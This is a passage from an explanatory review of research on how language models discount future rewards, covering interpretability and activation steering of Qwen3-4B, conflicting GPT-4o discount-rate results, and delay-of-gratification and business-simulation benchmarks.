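In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce such choices. They studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without writing out its reasoning first. Text passes through the model's layers in turn, and each layer computes a set of numbers called activations.

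The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the model is dealing with a short-term or a long-term option. It worked best at layer 26, where it was right 99.2% of the time. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, so they also used activation patching. This involves running the model on two prompts that lead to different choices, copying some activations from one run into the other, and checking whether the choice changes. Four methods, including these two, pointed to layers 17 to 35. In the patching test, the attention part of layer 24, which combines information from different places in the text, had the largest effect.

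The activations also clustered by the time horizon given in the prompt, in order from seconds to centuries. At the point where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, the activations then separated into two groups, one for each choice.

To change the model's choices, Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a vector pointing towards long-term options to its activations. This worked best at layers 19 to 22. At layer 22, adding the vector multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 77%. Reversing the vector favored short-term answers. In longer texts, the same method shifted the model between dealing with immediate problems and planning strategy. Making the vector even stronger damaged the quality of the text.

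Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the evidence for steering suggestive. The same vector had only a weak effect at layer 26, where the probe performed best, so the layer where a preference is easiest to read isn't the best place to change it. The layers are not specific to time, since a probe could also read from them how reliable a chain of reasoning had been. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar gap in a grid world, where information that is easy to read from an agent's activations need not drive its actions.

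The model's stable preference also didn't enable it to plan for a deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered it $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and said the money had to serve a goal one to five years away. Only the $20,000 would arrive in time, but the model chose the larger sum in 47% to 53% of cases, depending mostly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models they tested, only some leading commercial ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly in at least 95% of cases. The smaller Claude models among them relied on a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

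### Why the results disagree

GPT-4o appears in three of these studies, with three different results.

| Study | Choice | Result for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | $1,000 now or $500 to $30,000 in 1 to 60 months | Hyperbolic discounting |
| Fish and colleagues | $100 now or up to $250 in one month to five years, for a user | About 6.7% a year, fairly reliable |
| Mazyaki and colleagues | Eight choices involving about 20 cents | Scattered answers |

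The first two results suggest that GPT-4o was far less patient in Mazeika and colleagues' test than when it chose for a user. At 6.7% a year, an exponential curve falls to 0.72 after five years, and a hyperbola that matches it at two and a half years falls to 0.73. The two curves are so close that data which a hyperbola fits well and an exponential fits poorly must come from much steeper discounting.

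Rios-Sialer and colleagues' results also show that a model can be patient compared with people on one test and still look very impatient next to the results of another. On a standard questionnaire with 27 choices, they found that models discounted 3 to 8 times less steeply than people. If delays are in days, as is usual for this questionnaire, $100 in a year is worth about $17 now at their rate for people and $39 to $63 at the models' rates. At the rates in EconEvals, it would be worth $89 to $96.

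One likely reason is who receives the money. A model that chooses for a user may be giving ordinary financial advice, based on interest rates rather than on anyone's patience. Under Mazeika and colleagues' general prompt, the model instead picks which of two states of the world it would prefer, and it isn't clear what a model would do with $1,000.

Training text may contribute too, since it includes both explanations of compound interest and reports of experiments in which people discount hyperbolically. A model might draw on the explanations when asked about a user's money and on the reports when asked about its own preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training data helps explain why larger models' values resemble one another. If so, larger models might fit a hyperbolic curve better because they reproduce human answers more accurately, not because they care about time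 as humans do. The experiments on models can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Small changes in wording don't seem to explain the differences. Fish and colleagues gave the user 36 names in tests with six models, and the choice of model accounted for 97.9% of the variation in the estimated rates. Larger changes can matter more, as they did with the finance minister and the different languages. Reasoning before answering can also move choices in either direction. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' tests, it made a 4-billion-parameter model more present-biased and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

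The studies also treat irregular answers differently. Mazeika and colleagues exclude models without a consistent curve from their main comparison, Fish and colleagues give them a low reliability score, and Tak and colleagues report Qwen3-4B's reversed pattern as a finding. A reader who sees only the fitted curves may therefore overestimate how many models have a stable discount rate.

### Waiting and investing in longer tasks

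In most of these tests, the model's answer has no consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead makes 20 models perform the tasks they choose. Given a shorter and a longer version of a task, the models chose the shorter one more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. However, these choices concern the kind of work rather than when a reward would arrive.

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) used a version of the marshmallow test in which models had to wait step by step. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could take a reward of 1 at any of about 20 steps, or get 2 by waiting until the end. In 19,200 runs, it took the 1 immediately 12.5% of the time, took it later 11.6% of the time, and waited until the end 75.9% of the time.

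An exponential discounter would wait if its factor per step were above roughly 0.965. Once an exponential or hyperbolic discounter had decided to wait, it would never give in later, because the 2 gets closer with every step while the 1 stays the same. So a fixed discount curve can't explain the runs in which the model waited at first and then gave in. Random variation might explain them, and so might the other agents' behavior, since the model gave in more often when it could see what they did. The assigned character had a much larger effect. At any given step, the odds of giving in were 66 times higher for a model playing a child than for one playing an adult. When the model wasn't assigned an age or a liking for sweets, nearly every run ended with the larger reward.

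An agent can also neglect the future without discounting it, by failing to look ahead. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, distinguish discounting from this failure by estimating two quantities from an agent's behavior in games, its discount factor and the probability that it looks only one step ahead when it makes a decision. An agent with a fixed discount factor and no randomness would decide the same way every time it faced the same choice between a quick gain and an investment. An agent that plans ahead only 60% of the time might invest when it does and take the quick gain when it doesn't, even if it fully values later rewards whenever it considers them.

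Abels and colleagues also compared models' stated preferences about fairness and the environment with their behavior. Preferences from 15 standard tests didn't consistently predict how models behaved in three games about shared resources and public goods, but estimates from one game helped predict behavior in the others. If the same holds for time preferences, a discount rate from a questionnaire may be a poor guide to how an agent will manage a long project, and its behavior on another project may be a better one.

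Simulated businesses offer such a test, because an agent has to spend early to earn more later. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), 12 models ran a startup for a simulated year, and only three consistently ended with more than the $200,000 they started with. *SidConArena* (2026) compares early investment with late payoff more directly. It uses a trading game in which only the final score counts, so a good player buys productive assets early, lets them compound and converts the proceeds into points near the end. The paper describes a typical failure in which an agent saves its resources and makes decisions that each look reasonable on their own, but buys too few productive assets early and finishes weakly.

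Such an agent behaves as if it discounted the future steeply, but it may have failed to work out what an early purchase would be worth later. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) gives evidence that a model can notice a delayed effect and still not act on it. In its 90-day simulation of a wholesale business, customers who receive incomplete deliveries reduce their orders weeks later. Only 3 of 16 leading models did better than a fixed rule for buying stock. The models often wrote a correct diagnosis in their notes but didn't change their purchases in time.
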